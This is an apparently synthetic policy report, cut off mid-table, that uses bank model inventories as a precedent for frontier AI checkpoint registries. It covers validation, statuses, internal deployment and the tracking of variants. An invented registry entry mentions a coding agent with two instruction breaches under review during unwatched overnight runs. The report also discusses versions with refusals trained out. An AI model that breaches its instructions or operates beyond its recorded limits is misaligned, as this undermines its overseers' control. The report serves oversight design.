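# Bank model inventories as a precedent for registries of frontier AI checkpoints

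## What a bank model inventory is, and why it is compared with a checkpoint registry

A bank model inventory is a firm-wide list of a bank's quantitative models. For each model, it records what the model is for, who is responsible for it, whether anyone independent has checked it, and where the bank must not use it. US bank supervisors told banks in April 2011 to keep such a list.

A checkpoint registry would do a comparable job inside a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model produces many saved copies of it, called checkpoints, which engineers use to make further versions. The registry would record which checkpoints and versions exist, what status each has, and what staff may use it for.

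We look at banks because they and their supervisors have written the most down about managing model risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on the risks of AI agents in finance, treats model risk management as a general discipline for any institution that hands important decisions to models and bears the consequences of their errors. It uses banking as its example because banking has codified the discipline furthest.

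### A credit score, and two ways it can do harm

Credit scoring is an everyday example of a bank model. When someone applies for a credit card, the bank puts their borrowing record into a formula, which produces a number that ranks them against others by how likely they are to repay. The bank approves applicants who score above a cut-off. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists other uses for the technique: raising credit lines on existing accounts, identifying the accounts most likely to be collectible, and flagging possible fraud.

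Supervisors count such a formula as a model because it applies statistical or similar theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. That definition dates from 2011 and appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in the version that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued to the banks it supervises. Under this definition, a model has an input component that takes in assumptions and data, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that presents the estimates in a form a manager can act on, here the score on a loan officer's screen. The inputs may consist entirely of expert judgement, but the output must be a number.

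Model risk is the chance that decisions based on a model's outputs will cause harm, either because errors in the model make the outputs wrong or because people misuse the correct outputs of a sound model.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax, a credit bureau that sells scores to lenders, put "test code" into a live server that runs scoring models, according to a consent order by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025). The server then calculated some inputs, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas from FICO and others ran on the wrong inputs until 8 April, so a score could be wrong even if the formula was correct. Equifax concluded that over 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 had lost 25 points or more. The CFPB found that thousands may have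 got worse credit terms as a result.

Misuse is harder to see, because nothing in the model is broken. By 1997, OCC examiners had found banks using scoring models for products, groups of applicants or parts of the country they weren't developed for, without checking that the models still worked. A bank can do this deliberately, to launch a new product, or gradually, as its customers change and the formula stays the same. Reviewing the code line by line will not catch this, but a bank might catch it by comparing how it now uses the model with the intended use recorded in its inventory.

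Connections between models also create risk. Two models may share a data source or an assumption, or one may use another's output as its input, so a single fault can affect both. The agencies therefore wrote, in the text that the FDIC reissued, that banks should consider model risk in the aggregate. They said the purpose of a single firm-wide list, kept in addition to any lists the business lines had, was to help banks do this.

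### Validation, effective challenge and the three lines of defence

Validation checks whether a model works as intended and where it stops working. In the FDIC text it has three core elements. Validators review the design, which for a credit score means asking whether the variables make sense and whether the people in the development data resemble current applicants. Once the model is running, they monitor it by comparing it with other models and tracking how often loan officers override it. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs rework. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, which for a credit score means waiting to see who defaulted. This comparison is called back-testing when it uses a period outside the development data. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until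 the deficiencies were fixed.

The people who validate a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in the result. Supervisors want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. Influence is easy to overlook, but even a very capable reviewer does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to listen. The agencies offered a practical sign of influence, which is a pattern of cases in which models or their uses had changed after validation. They were wary of relying on a model's users for criticism, since users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour.

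Many banks arrange these duties in three lines of defence, a scheme that the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, set out for models:

- The business unit that uses the model is the first line. The model owner usually sits there and is accountable for the model's development, use and performance. Owners also have to identify new or changed models promptly.
- Independent risk control is the second line. Its staff validate models, challenge the business unit's own tests, and have the authority to restrict a model's use.
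- Internal audit is the third line. Auditors do not repeat the validation. They find out whether owners and risk control did what the bank's policies require.

In a small bank, one manager may oversee both the developers and the validators. The OCC suggested sending disagreements between the two groups to a management committee, with that manager typically recused from the vote.

All of this depends on the inventory. If an owner never reports a model, risk control can't validate it or restrict its use. The 2011 guidance called for internal audit to assess the inventory's accuracy and completeness, but an auditor who starts from the inventory will see only the models on it. To find the others, someone has to search the business units.

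### The US guidance from 2000 to 2026

Before the 2011 guidance, the OCC's *Model Validation*, a bulletin of 30 May 2000, had already asked national banks to maintain a corporate-wide "catalogue of models and their applications", though it gave the catalogue only one sentence, under the heading of documentation. The OCC issued the bulletin after seeing several cases in which decision makers relied on erroneous estimates or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks, and many more in which banks escaped large losses only by luck. It was also worried about changes to models that senior management would generally not see. For example, a modest change to an assumption about interest-rate volatility could hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit.

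On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued it as supervisory letter SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), for all the banking organisations it supervised, with allowance for their size and complexity. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12, *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), which replaced the bulletin of 2000. The agencies kept validation at the core but widened the scope to how banks develop, use and govern models. The inventory now had its own passage and was to cover models in use, under development for use, or recently retired.

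The FDIC joined on 7 June 2017 with the FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), which it did not expect to concern banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The step was smaller than it looks. Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz (2017), in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?*, pointed out that the FDIC had already been applying the guidance for some time to its larger and more complex banks. (Levonian had signed the OCC's 2011 bulletin.)

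None of these documents is in force today. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC withdrew its 2011 bulletin, the examiners' handbook and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring the same day (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The FDIC rescinded its 2017 letter (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, states that it sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Its wording on inventories is also softer. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks should maintain one, but they now describe keeping one as "common industry practice". Maintaining an inventory was therefore an express supervisory expectation for almost exactly fifteen years.

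### Checkpoints, variants and internal deployment

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines checkpoints as snapshots of those parameters saved at specific points during training or fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose). Evaluators with access to a series of checkpoints can see how a capability or behaviour developed during training.

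Engineers can then make further versions of a model. They can attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters what the model does, train a smaller "student" model to imitate it (distillation), or merge the weights of several models into one. Each resulting variant has its own weights and possibly its own behaviour. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes existing software for tracking these variants. Experiment trackers store the settings and data references for each training run, and model registries manage versions and their readiness for deployment.

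*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 family of models, describes a working example of a checkpoint registry. The pipeline has five stages: two of training, then file conversion, deployment and benchmark evaluation. Each stage produces a manifest, a small file that describes its output. One copy stays beside the output and another goes into a central registry, so anyone who comes across a set of weights can trace its origin even when the registry is down. The registry mainly records where each checkpoint came from, along with how it scored, in sections for training runs, artifacts, deployments and evaluation runs. Bank supervisors wanted more from an inventory, above all the names of the people responsible and the restrictions on use.

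Such a record matters to people outside the company because of internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be doing real work, which separates it from one still in development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that performs privileged tasks for the developer, such as AI research or the upkeep of core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. That seems the better test for a registry, because a model sold to the public may have permissions inside the company that no customer could give it.

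A developer may hold many model versions that no outsider knows of, without necessarily hiding them. The most advanced systems exist inside the company first, and Stix and colleagues thought it likely that a growing number would stay there, possibly for as long as they are used. Charnock and colleagues cite a disclosure by Anthropic, a frontier developer, that its Mythos model was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. Some versions are unfit for sale by design. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use in research where restricted models would be less useful. Because an internal system has no customers who need it to stay the same, staff can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other systems without a release date ever marking a new version.

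Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Outsiders get none of this information about an internal model and learn of it only when the company chooses to share it. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law of 2025, requires developers to register, but registration does not show the state which systems a developer has.

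### The comparison

The distinction bankers draw between a model's errors and its misuse also applies to AI checkpoints. A helpful-only variant may be a sound tool for a research team in a closed test environment but would be a serious hazard in a public product. Staff who find the file without its history cannot tell which use its makers intended. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should list any model variation that warrants separate validation as a separate model and cross-reference it with the others.

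Other parts of the analogy are looser. A bank model produces estimates for a decision that someone can usually name, while a general-purpose model can be used for whatever its users choose. Bank guidance is also mostly about harm to the bank. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", but the feared harms from frontier AI would fall largely on people other than the developer, much as the Equifax error fell on borrowers.

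Even so, banks have had to find every model in a large organisation, record it, and keep the entry accurate as the model changes. Developers would have to do the same for a checkpoint registry. Banks' fifteen years of practice provide evidence on what such lists cost, how complete they are, and how far supervisors can enforce them.

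## What an inventory entry records

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote two paragraphs on the model inventory, one on which models belonged on the list and who should keep it, and the other on what to record about each model. They called the items to record "general guidelines" and accepted shorter entries for simpler models. Their wording, which the FDIC kept, also ranked the items. An entry "should" cover a model's purpose, use, restrictions, condition, last update and policy exceptions. They described listing inputs, component models and outputs as "useful", and put people and dates last, among "other items".

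### What each item is for

Most of the entry depends on the model's purpose and the products its developers intended it for. Validators need to know the purpose before they can choose test data, and a supervisor about to examine a bank's credit card business can use this information to find every model behind it. The entry also records the model's actual use, or its expected use if nobody uses it yet. Recording actual use commits the bank to asking its staff from time to time what they do with the model. If their answer no longer matches the purpose, a manager can stop the new use or send it for validation.

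Restrictions on use matter most to people who had no part in setting them. Validators may find that a credit model works for salaried borrowers but not for the self-employed. If they record this limit only in their own report, another team in the bank that wants to use the model may never learn of it. Internal auditors need the record too, since their role under the 2011 guidance included evaluating how the bank set and monitored such limits.

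A bank that records each model's inputs, component models and outputs can trace a fault. A lender that learned of the Equifax error in 2022 could have searched the recorded inputs for every model that used the affected scores. If validators reject a house-price forecast, the record of component models shows which mortgage models rely on it. The record of outputs shows which decisions depend on a model's results, so a manager who wants to switch the model off can see who still needs them.

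A plain statement of whether the model is working lets an executive scan hundreds of entries, but it is only as reliable as the check behind it. The date of the last update is most useful next to the date of the last validation, because if the update came later, staff may be relying on a version the validators have never seen. The 2011 guidance called for banks to validate material changes before putting them into use.

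A policy exception often means that a bank is using a model that doesn't yet meet its own rules. The OCC described exceptions as generally temporary. For example, senior management or the board might provisionally approve a model while staff fixed a problem. Listing all open exceptions in one place lets a supervisor find any that have lasted for years and ask why.

An examiner can use the names to decide whom to interview and to check whether the same person built and validated the model. A bank can use the dates of completed and planned validations to staff its validation team, and an auditor can use them to count overdue validations. The last item, the time frame in which the model should remain valid, is hard to fill in because developers have to commit in advance to a date when conditions will have changed too much from those in their data. The bank then has to decide whether to keep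 the model past that date, when it might otherwise have let it run on.

### Coverage, the keeper of the list and the model owner

The 2011 rule covered models in use, models under development and recently retired models. Listing models under development lets validators see what work they will have to finish before launch. The inventory passage does not explain why retired models should be listed, but a footnote in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, gives two reasons: knowing why a model was dropped can help developers build the next one, and the old model can serve as a check on its replacement. Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), wants institutions to keep the retired model itself, with its documentation, for a set period as a benchmark or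 fallback. That expectation is in OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. A model's decisions can also outlast it, since a bank may hold a 30-year mortgage long after retiring the model that approved the loan.

The agencies wanted "a specific party" to maintain the firm-wide list. Without one, nobody is well placed to see how models are connected. Suppose the economics team builds a house-price forecast that both the mortgage and the commercial lending units use. The economists list it as a model, and the two units list it as an input, perhaps under different names. Only someone who holds all three lists can see that one bad forecast would damage both loan books. Naming the party also establishes who is responsible when a model is missing from the list.

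Whoever keeps the inventory depends on model owners for its contents. Under the 2011 guidance, owners were accountable for a model's use and performance, had to make sure it went through validation and approval, and had to give validators the information they needed. Of the people involved, however, the agencies included only those responsible for development and validation among the inventory items, not the owner. The OCC added the owner and users, listed by title or group, in its 2021 handbook.

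In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority holds an individual owner accountable for ensuring that the model is in the inventory and that its information is accurate and current. In Canada, OSFI allows the owner to be a whole unit and describes the job more as coordinating development, monitoring and paperwork. The UK approach looks like the better one for checkpoint registries to copy, because it makes clear who must correct a wrong entry.

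### The 2026 wording

The guidance that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued in April 2026 covers inventories in two sentences. The first describes inventories as common practice for models "under development or in use", and the second says an effective inventory holds "sufficient information to understand model risks", both individually and in the aggregate. The agencies dropped the earlier list of items to record, the mention of retired models and the call for a specific party to maintain the inventory. The passage on roles now mentions only the "individual(s) responsible for key activities", not a model owner. The guidance also no longer explicitly tasks internal audit with assessing whether the inventory is accurate and complete.

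A bank with a working inventory has little reason to remove fields from it. It could hardly understand the risk of misuse, for example, without knowing what a model is for. The change will probably affect mainly the items that take effort to maintain and that few people consult. Banks are most likely to drop entries for retired models. Examiners who find no restrictions field can also no longer just cite the text. They would have to show that the bank cannot understand its risks without that field.

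The 2026 sentence is a good statement of what an inventory is for, but the 2011 list and the longer lists that other supervisors wrote later will be more useful to anyone designing a registry from scratch.

### The OCC handbook, SS1/23 and Guideline E-23

The OCC gave examiners 23 items that an inventory "may include". It kept everything on the 2011 list and added basic facts left implicit in the earlier text, such as an identifier, a version number, an approval date, and whether the bank or a third party built the model. Other additions cover known weaknesses, including a model's issues, progress in fixing them, and any overlays, which are adjustments that staff make to the model's results. The OCC withdrew the list with the rest of the handbook in 2026.

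SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sorts the information in an inventory entry into four groups: purpose and use, assumptions and limitations, validation findings, and governance. It expects each entry to include the bank's comparison of the model's intended and actual uses. It also introduces "operating boundaries", meaning the range of data that developers used to estimate the model. A loan-default model built on years when unemployment stayed between 4% and 6% is outside its boundaries at 9%, and the bank should assume that the risk is higher there. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) sets out minor changes that left the inventory expectations as they were.

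Canada's list has two levels. For every model it identifies, an institution records at least six things: an ID, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin. If the model carries more than negligible risk, OSFI expects eleven more, including the version, the reviewer, the approver, the data sources and the approved uses. Staff have to ask before using a model for anything outside its approved uses, whereas if the inventory listed restrictions instead, they might assume that anything not forbidden was allowed.

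| Subject | 2011 guidance | OCC, 2021 | Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023 | OSFI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Actual or expected use | Actual or expected use | Intended use compared with actual use | Description of use; approved uses |
| Limits | Restrictions on use | Restrictions and other controls | Operating boundaries; limitations | Limitations, exceptions and extra requirements |
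| Owner | Not listed | By title or group | On record for every model, but not among the inventory examples | Listed |
| Links to other models | Component models | Component models; dependencies | An aim of the inventory, but not among its examples | Dependencies |
| Level of risk | Not listed | Type and level of risk | Model tier | Risk rating |
| Looking ahead | Period of expected validity | Period of expected validity | Frequency of future validation | Next review date |
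| Retired models | If recent | If recent | Yes | For a period the institution finds reasonable |

The British and Canadian lists include a schedule for checking a model again, but no expiry date. A schedule is easier to fill in truthfully than an expiry date, and it lets developers avoid the awkward question of how long their assumptions will hold.

### A mortgage model and a checkpoint

The two entries below use the 2011 items, plus an identifier and an owner from the OCC's list. The bank, the AI developer and all the details are invented. The bank's model estimates how likely mortgage borrowers are to default. The developer's model is an unreleased checkpoint that engineers trained further to write code and that staff use internally. "Missing" marks information that a checkpoint registry needs but that none of the bank lists has in this form.

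| Item | Mortgage-default model | Unreleased checkpoint | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | MD-014, version 3.2 | R7-code-2, saved 3 September 2026 | Transfers |
| Purpose and products | Estimate the chance that a borrower falls 90 days behind within a year, to set loan-loss reserves; fixed-rate home loans | Write and debug code for the team that runs the training computers | Transfers |
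| Actual use | Reserves; since September 2026, also pricing new loans | Coding; since October 2026, also overnight runs with nobody watching | Transfers |
| Restrictions on use | Not for investment properties | No internet access; a person approves changes to shared code | Transfers |
| Inputs and sources | Credit score (credit bureau); loan size relative to home value (bank's loan system); unemployment rate (government statistics) | Staff instructions; company code; results from the tools it runs | Redefine |
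| Component models | House-price forecast HP-006 | A second model that screens commands before they run | Transfers |
| Outputs and intended use | A probability, for the reserves team | Code, and commands that run on company machines | Redefine |
| Working properly | Yes: 2025 defaults were close to the forecast | Coding: yes. Following instructions: two breaches under review | Redefine |
| Last update | 12 January 2026 | Weights: none since saving. Tools: 21 October 2026 | Redefine |
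| Policy exceptions | Pricing before validation of that use, until 31 December 2026 | Overnight runs before evaluation, until 15 December 2026 | Transfers |
| Responsible people | Owner: head of mortgage risk. Named developer and validator | Owner: head of infrastructure. Named trainer and evaluator | Transfers |
| Validation dates | Done February 2026; next February 2027 | Done 10 September 2026; next 14 December 2026 | Transfers |
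| Period of validity | To the end of 2027, if unemployment stays under 8% | Until tools, permissions or standing instructions change | Redefine |
| Parent checkpoint | No such field | R7-base, step 410,000 | Missing |
| Location of weights | No such field | Two encrypted stores; one evaluation server | Missing |
| Access list | No such field | 60 people may use it; 4 may copy or retrain it | Missing |
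| Dangerous-capability results | No such field | Cyberattack test: under the company's limit. Biological-weapons test: not run | Missing |

A manager reading the bank's entry would notice that staff are pricing loans with a model meant for reserves, and that permission to do so expires at the end of the year. In the AI company's entry, the evaluation dates from September, but engineers changed the checkpoint's tools in October, so the evaluation has lapsed under the entry's terms. Both managers find the problem by comparing one item in the entry with another. Eight of the thirteen items in the bank's entry can be used for a checkpoint with only their contents changed.

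Inputs need a new definition because a bank can name each source of data its model uses, while a general-purpose model accepts whatever staff or tools give it. Listing the input as "text" would be correct but useless, so the developer would do better to record who can give the model instructions, which systems it reads from, and whether any of that material comes from outside the company. If the model can act, the entry for outputs should cover what it can change as well as what it produces. "Working properly" also has to cover conduct, since a coding agent can finish its task but break its instructions along the way.

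The fields for last update and period of validity suit checkpoints poorly for a related reason. A saved checkpoint never changes, because updating the weights produces a different one, but its tools, permissions and standing instructions can. A calendar date is therefore a poor guide to when an evaluation expires, and a list of triggering events would work better. OSFI already has institutions revisit a model's risk rating after a material change in its use, data or infrastructure. When Canadian firms asked how to approve changes to models that learn continuously, OSFI told them to set their own criteria for a material change. It also warned that a model may be riskier than its rating suggests when staff use it outside the production environment, because the production controls no longer apply. Developers could apply that warning to checkpoints that staff use before any release.

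The closest equivalent to a parent checkpoint in a bank inventory is a cross-reference between variations of a model. A cross-reference shows that two models are related but not which one came from the other. Evaluators who discover a hidden fault in a checkpoint need that information to find all its descendants. The registry in *SLAI T-Rex* already records this kind of ancestry.

A checkpoint registry records the location of the weights and the access list for security. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has the whole model and can train away its safeguards, whereas a bank's model for predicting loan defaults is a formula of limited use elsewhere. Banks keep some record of who uses a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants users on record and holds them accountable for keeping to the model's intended purpose. A checkpoint registry also has to distinguish the many people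 who may query a model from the few who may copy its weights or train it further.

Dangerous-capability results have no real counterpart in banking. Validators of a mortgage model check whether it does its job and have no reason to ask what else it can do. Developers of a general-purpose model have to ask, because the training that makes it good at fixing code may also make it good at breaking into computers. The entry should give the date of each test and the tools the model had, since a model can do more with better tools. It should also list the tests that nobody has run, because readers can easily assume that the model passed any test without a recorded result.

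## Which models go on the list

Before filling in an entry, a bank has to decide whether a piece of software is a model, which depends on the kind of calculation it does. The bank also has to decide whether a new version of a listed model needs its own entry, which depends on how much the bank can learn about one version by testing the other.

### What counts as a model

The 2011 definition required three components (input, processing and reporting) and estimates based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. This definition is hard to apply to banks' software for catching money laundering. A program that flags every cash deposit above a fixed sum takes in data and produces a report, but it doesn't estimate anything. The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, gave simple flags of this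 kind as an example of something that was probably not a model, because a component might be missing. A program that scores each customer's risk from many pieces of data is more likely to have all three. For programs in between, the agencies called the decision "bank-specific".

The definition of a model varied among banks and other firms. Some counted any tool that performed a quantitative transformation, according to a Society of Actuaries newsletter (2018), while others also required some uncertainty or judgement in the calculation. Two banks with identical software could therefore report very different numbers of models.

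In 2026 the agencies narrowed the definition to a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, dropping "mathematical" from the list. The consultancy Patomak noted in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that they also dropped the three components. The Federal Reserve text excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. It also excludes deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. Generative and agentic AI are also excluded.

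Under this wording, a spreadsheet that adds up branch deposits is not a model, but one that forecasts loan defaults may be, if it is complex enough. The agencies didn't say how complex it must be. The exclusion for rules has a similar gap. If analysts used a statistical study of past cases to set the threshold for flagging deposits, statistical theory arguably underlies the rule's design, and the rule may still count as a model.

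The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, by contrast, counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, partly to cover systems that recommend products to customers. It also raised the possibility of applying some model controls to complex rule-based systems that matter to the business but are not models. Several firms objected that this could cover calculations nobody had ever treated as models. In reply, the regulator gave the examples of anti-money-laundering systems and electronic trading systems with many interdependent parts. The British definition is the better starting point for a checkpoint registry because a general-purpose AI model mostly produces text and actions, not estimates.

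### The incentive to call it a tool

The OCC told its examiners in 2021 that controls on quantitative tools that are not models "may be significantly less robust". An owner who calls a program a tool rather than a model may therefore avoid independent validation and the delay it brings. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, said that applying the 2011 guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, the trade news site PYMNTS reported. The owner usually also knows the program best, so the label is hard for anyone else to dispute.

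The best public record of such disputes is a letter from the American Bankers Association (2021), written after regulators asked how well the 2011 guidance suited anti-money-laundering work. The association looked at four types of system: transaction monitoring, screening against sanctions lists, detection scenarios and customer risk ratings. For each type, some banks classified their systems as models and others did not, with large and small banks on both sides. One banker said examiners had decided that the bank's customer risk rating was not a model but that its sanctions screening was. That looks backwards, because a risk rating is closer to an estimate than a name match is.

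Examiners also pushed banks to classify too many systems as models. The association complained that most compliance systems were treated as models by default because they were important. Some members of the Bank Policy Institute (2021) said examiners had told them to follow the guidance exactly for compliance tools, while other banks kept their simpler tools outside it under separate controls. Both groups wanted banks to have more say over these decisions, and neither named the banks whose experiences it reported. Their letters are good evidence that classification was inconsistent, but weaker evidence about whether the examiners or the banks were right.

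The 2011 guidance described spreadsheets and other user-built applications as "particularly prone to model risk". The UK's Building Societies Association (BSA, 2022) accepted that calculators and basic spreadsheets carry risks, but wanted firms to treat these as ordinary operational risks and keep model risk management for "true, genuine models". The US agencies have now moved close to the BSA's position.

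Domino's *How to navigate SR 26-2*, a blog post by a company that sells model-governance software, objects that errors actually happen in spreadsheets. It cites the model JPMorgan used in 2012 to estimate how much a trading portfolio could lose. A US Senate subcommittee, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, found that this model had untested components and depended on staff uploading key trading data by hand every day. A tool that estimates losses on a portfolio of hundreds of billions of dollars would count as a model under either US definition, so the example is better evidence about the manual steps around a model, which a bank can easily leave off its list.

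The new official guidance defines "model" more narrowly, which supports banks in shortening their lists. KPMG's *From compliance to value* (2026), a consultancy's advice on the guidance, says the narrower definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping". It also advises banks to confirm which other controls will cover the tools they drop.

One safeguard is to have someone other than the owner decide which models go on the list. O'Reilly's *Model Onboarding*, a chapter for users of model-risk software, describes a bank's model risk group assessing each candidate before it enters the inventory. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), from another software vendor, argues that classification is a control that needs independent challenge, because banks now check models according to their importance. Both safeguards depend on the owner submitting the program.

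An inventory is more useful if it lists every quantitative tool, not only models, because a reviewer can then check the tools that owners say aren't models. The OCC advised banks in 2021 to keep an inventory of this kind. UK Finance's *When model and end user computing governance collide*, a vendor's post on the trade body's blog, suggests a single inventory for models and user-built files, which can number in the tens of thousands. Staff could then promote a file to model status or downgrade it as its importance changed. Owners have less reason to hide a file if listing it doesn't automatically trigger a full validation.

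An AI developer could avoid much of the argument over definitions by listing every file of trained weights, including those labeled "research". A model can move from experiments into daily work without anyone deciding to deploy it, so a registry that leaves out experiments may never list it. Kwon and Casper point out that the frontier AI laws of California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but that neither law defines the word.

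### When a version needs its own entry

Under the 2011 guidance, a variation of a model got its own cross-referenced entry if it warranted separate validation. The agencies left this rule out in 2026, but it is still the most useful one for a checkpoint registry, because a checkpoint would get its own entry only if it were judged to need separate testing.

Suppose a bank uses the same software to predict defaults on home loans and car loans, with different settings for each. Validators would need different data for each product, so the inventory should have two entries, even if there is only one program file. If the bank then installs the home-loan version on three servers, those three copies still need only one entry.

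The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about what validation involves. One bank told the American Bankers Association that it treated about 60 transaction-monitoring rules as a single model, while examiners expected it to validate every rule. If each rule warranted a separate validation, the bank needed about 60 entries. But the examiners may have wanted validators only to check every part of one model, as the 2011 guidance called for.

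Banks had similar trouble with changes to existing models. Under the FDIC text, banks were to validate "material changes", but the text did not define them. In 2021 the agencies added that banks could make less material changes without revalidating the model, or could revalidate only some of its components. This did not resolve the problem for sanctions screening systems, which banks may need to adjust daily. Several bankers told the association that when they were unsure whether a change was material, they delayed or abandoned it.

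When a bank changes a model, the new version often replaces the old one, so the bank can keep the same entry and update the version number. AI developers more often keep both versions, and if both stay in use, each may need its own entry.

### Five checkpoint cases

Training software automatically saves routine mid-training snapshots, mainly so that engineers can restart a run after a failure. Nobody plans to use most of them, so they don't need separate validation. One entry for the whole training run is enough, with a list of the snapshots and their locations. A snapshot needs its own entry and validation once staff use it or start a new branch of training from it.

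The checkpoint at the end of a reinforcement learning run clearly needs its own entry. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards it for good results. Developers do this to change what the model can do or how it behaves, so tests of the earlier checkpoint are no longer enough. The 2011 guidance called for validation after any redevelopment of a model. It is less clear whether another entry is needed if engineers continue the run for one more day, because they can't tell from the training settings alone whether the extra day changed anything important.

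Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. If the copy behaves like the original, as they intend, it needs no separate validation. But they have to test the copy to find out whether it does, so this rule is circular. Bank modellers have this problem less often because they can usually work out from a simple formula how much a small change will alter the result, which nobody can do by reading billions of weights.

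To reduce costs, testers can give the original and the copy the same tasks and order a full evaluation if the results differ by more than a set amount. The FDIC text described a comparable test for adjusted bank models, in which the bank compares both versions' forecasts with what happened. It also warned that a close match with a benchmark can give false comfort. For example, a compressed model might write code as well as the original but refuse dangerous requests less reliably, and a comparison based only on coding tasks would not detect this.

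**A version with refusals trained out** needs its own entry, even if its skills are the same as the original's. Many safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a pass by the original is no evidence about a version trained to comply. The cross-reference between the two entries is useful because results from the modified version can apply to the original. If the version without refusals can help plan a cyberattack, the original may have the same ability behind its refusals.

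A registry that counts files would show no change when an existing checkpoint gets new tools. The 2011 guidance called for particular care when a bank used an existing model in a new application before validating it there. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists "access to additional tools" among the events that can require a developer to update its report on a model, as Kwon and Casper note. A calculator probably makes little difference, while permission to run commands on company servers calls for a new evaluation. Many tools fall between these, and a developer may have to evaluate the model with the tool to find out whether a new evaluation is needed. If one team keeps the old setup while another gets server access, the registry needs two entries for the same weights. Each entry therefore has to describe a checkpoint together with its tools and permissions.

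Small changes can also add up. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. Each change looks minor, but by March the system may be able to do much more than it could in January. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to guard against the same build-up in models that recalibrate themselves. An AI developer can guard against it by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, however many versions came in between.

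### A default for untested versions

It isn't always clear in advance whether a version needs testing, so a sensible default is to give every new version or setup its own entry, marked untested, until someone other than its maker agrees that it can share another entry. Routine snapshots would instead stay under their training run's entry as long as nobody uses them for anything else. Training software could create entries automatically, so that whether a version is listed would not depend on an engineer's view of what counts as a new model.

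An untested version should inherit its parent's restrictions and known faults, but none of its approvals. If a coding model has no internet access, a compressed copy would have none either, and staff could not use the original's test results to justify loosening the copy's restrictions. Inherited restrictions would be too weak for a version trained to stop refusing requests, because whoever set them may have relied on the parent's refusals. That version should stay in a closed test environment until evaluators have checked it.

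Bank guidance has long allowed banks to use some models before validating them. The FDIC text called for a bank in this position to tell users and senior management, and to make up for the uncertainty with other controls. Staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to checks such as deadlines for finishing the validation and limits on use. The Federal Reserve still suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't yet validated. An AI developer could likewise let staff use an untested version for low-risk work until a set date. Without such an exception, engineers might delay or abandon changes, as some bankers did, or stop reporting new versions.

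## Validation status and approved uses

An inventory works as a control only if each entry has a status that determines what staff may do with the model, including whether they may use it at all, and someone has the authority to enforce that status.

### Four statuses

The 2011 guidance had no fixed set of statuses, but the situations it described fit into four.

| Status | When it applies | What staff may do |
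|---|---|---|
| Not validated | Nobody independent has finished checking this version | Nothing, unless a temporary exception covers the use |
| Validated | Validators have finished, and their findings are on record | Only the uses that someone with authority has approved |
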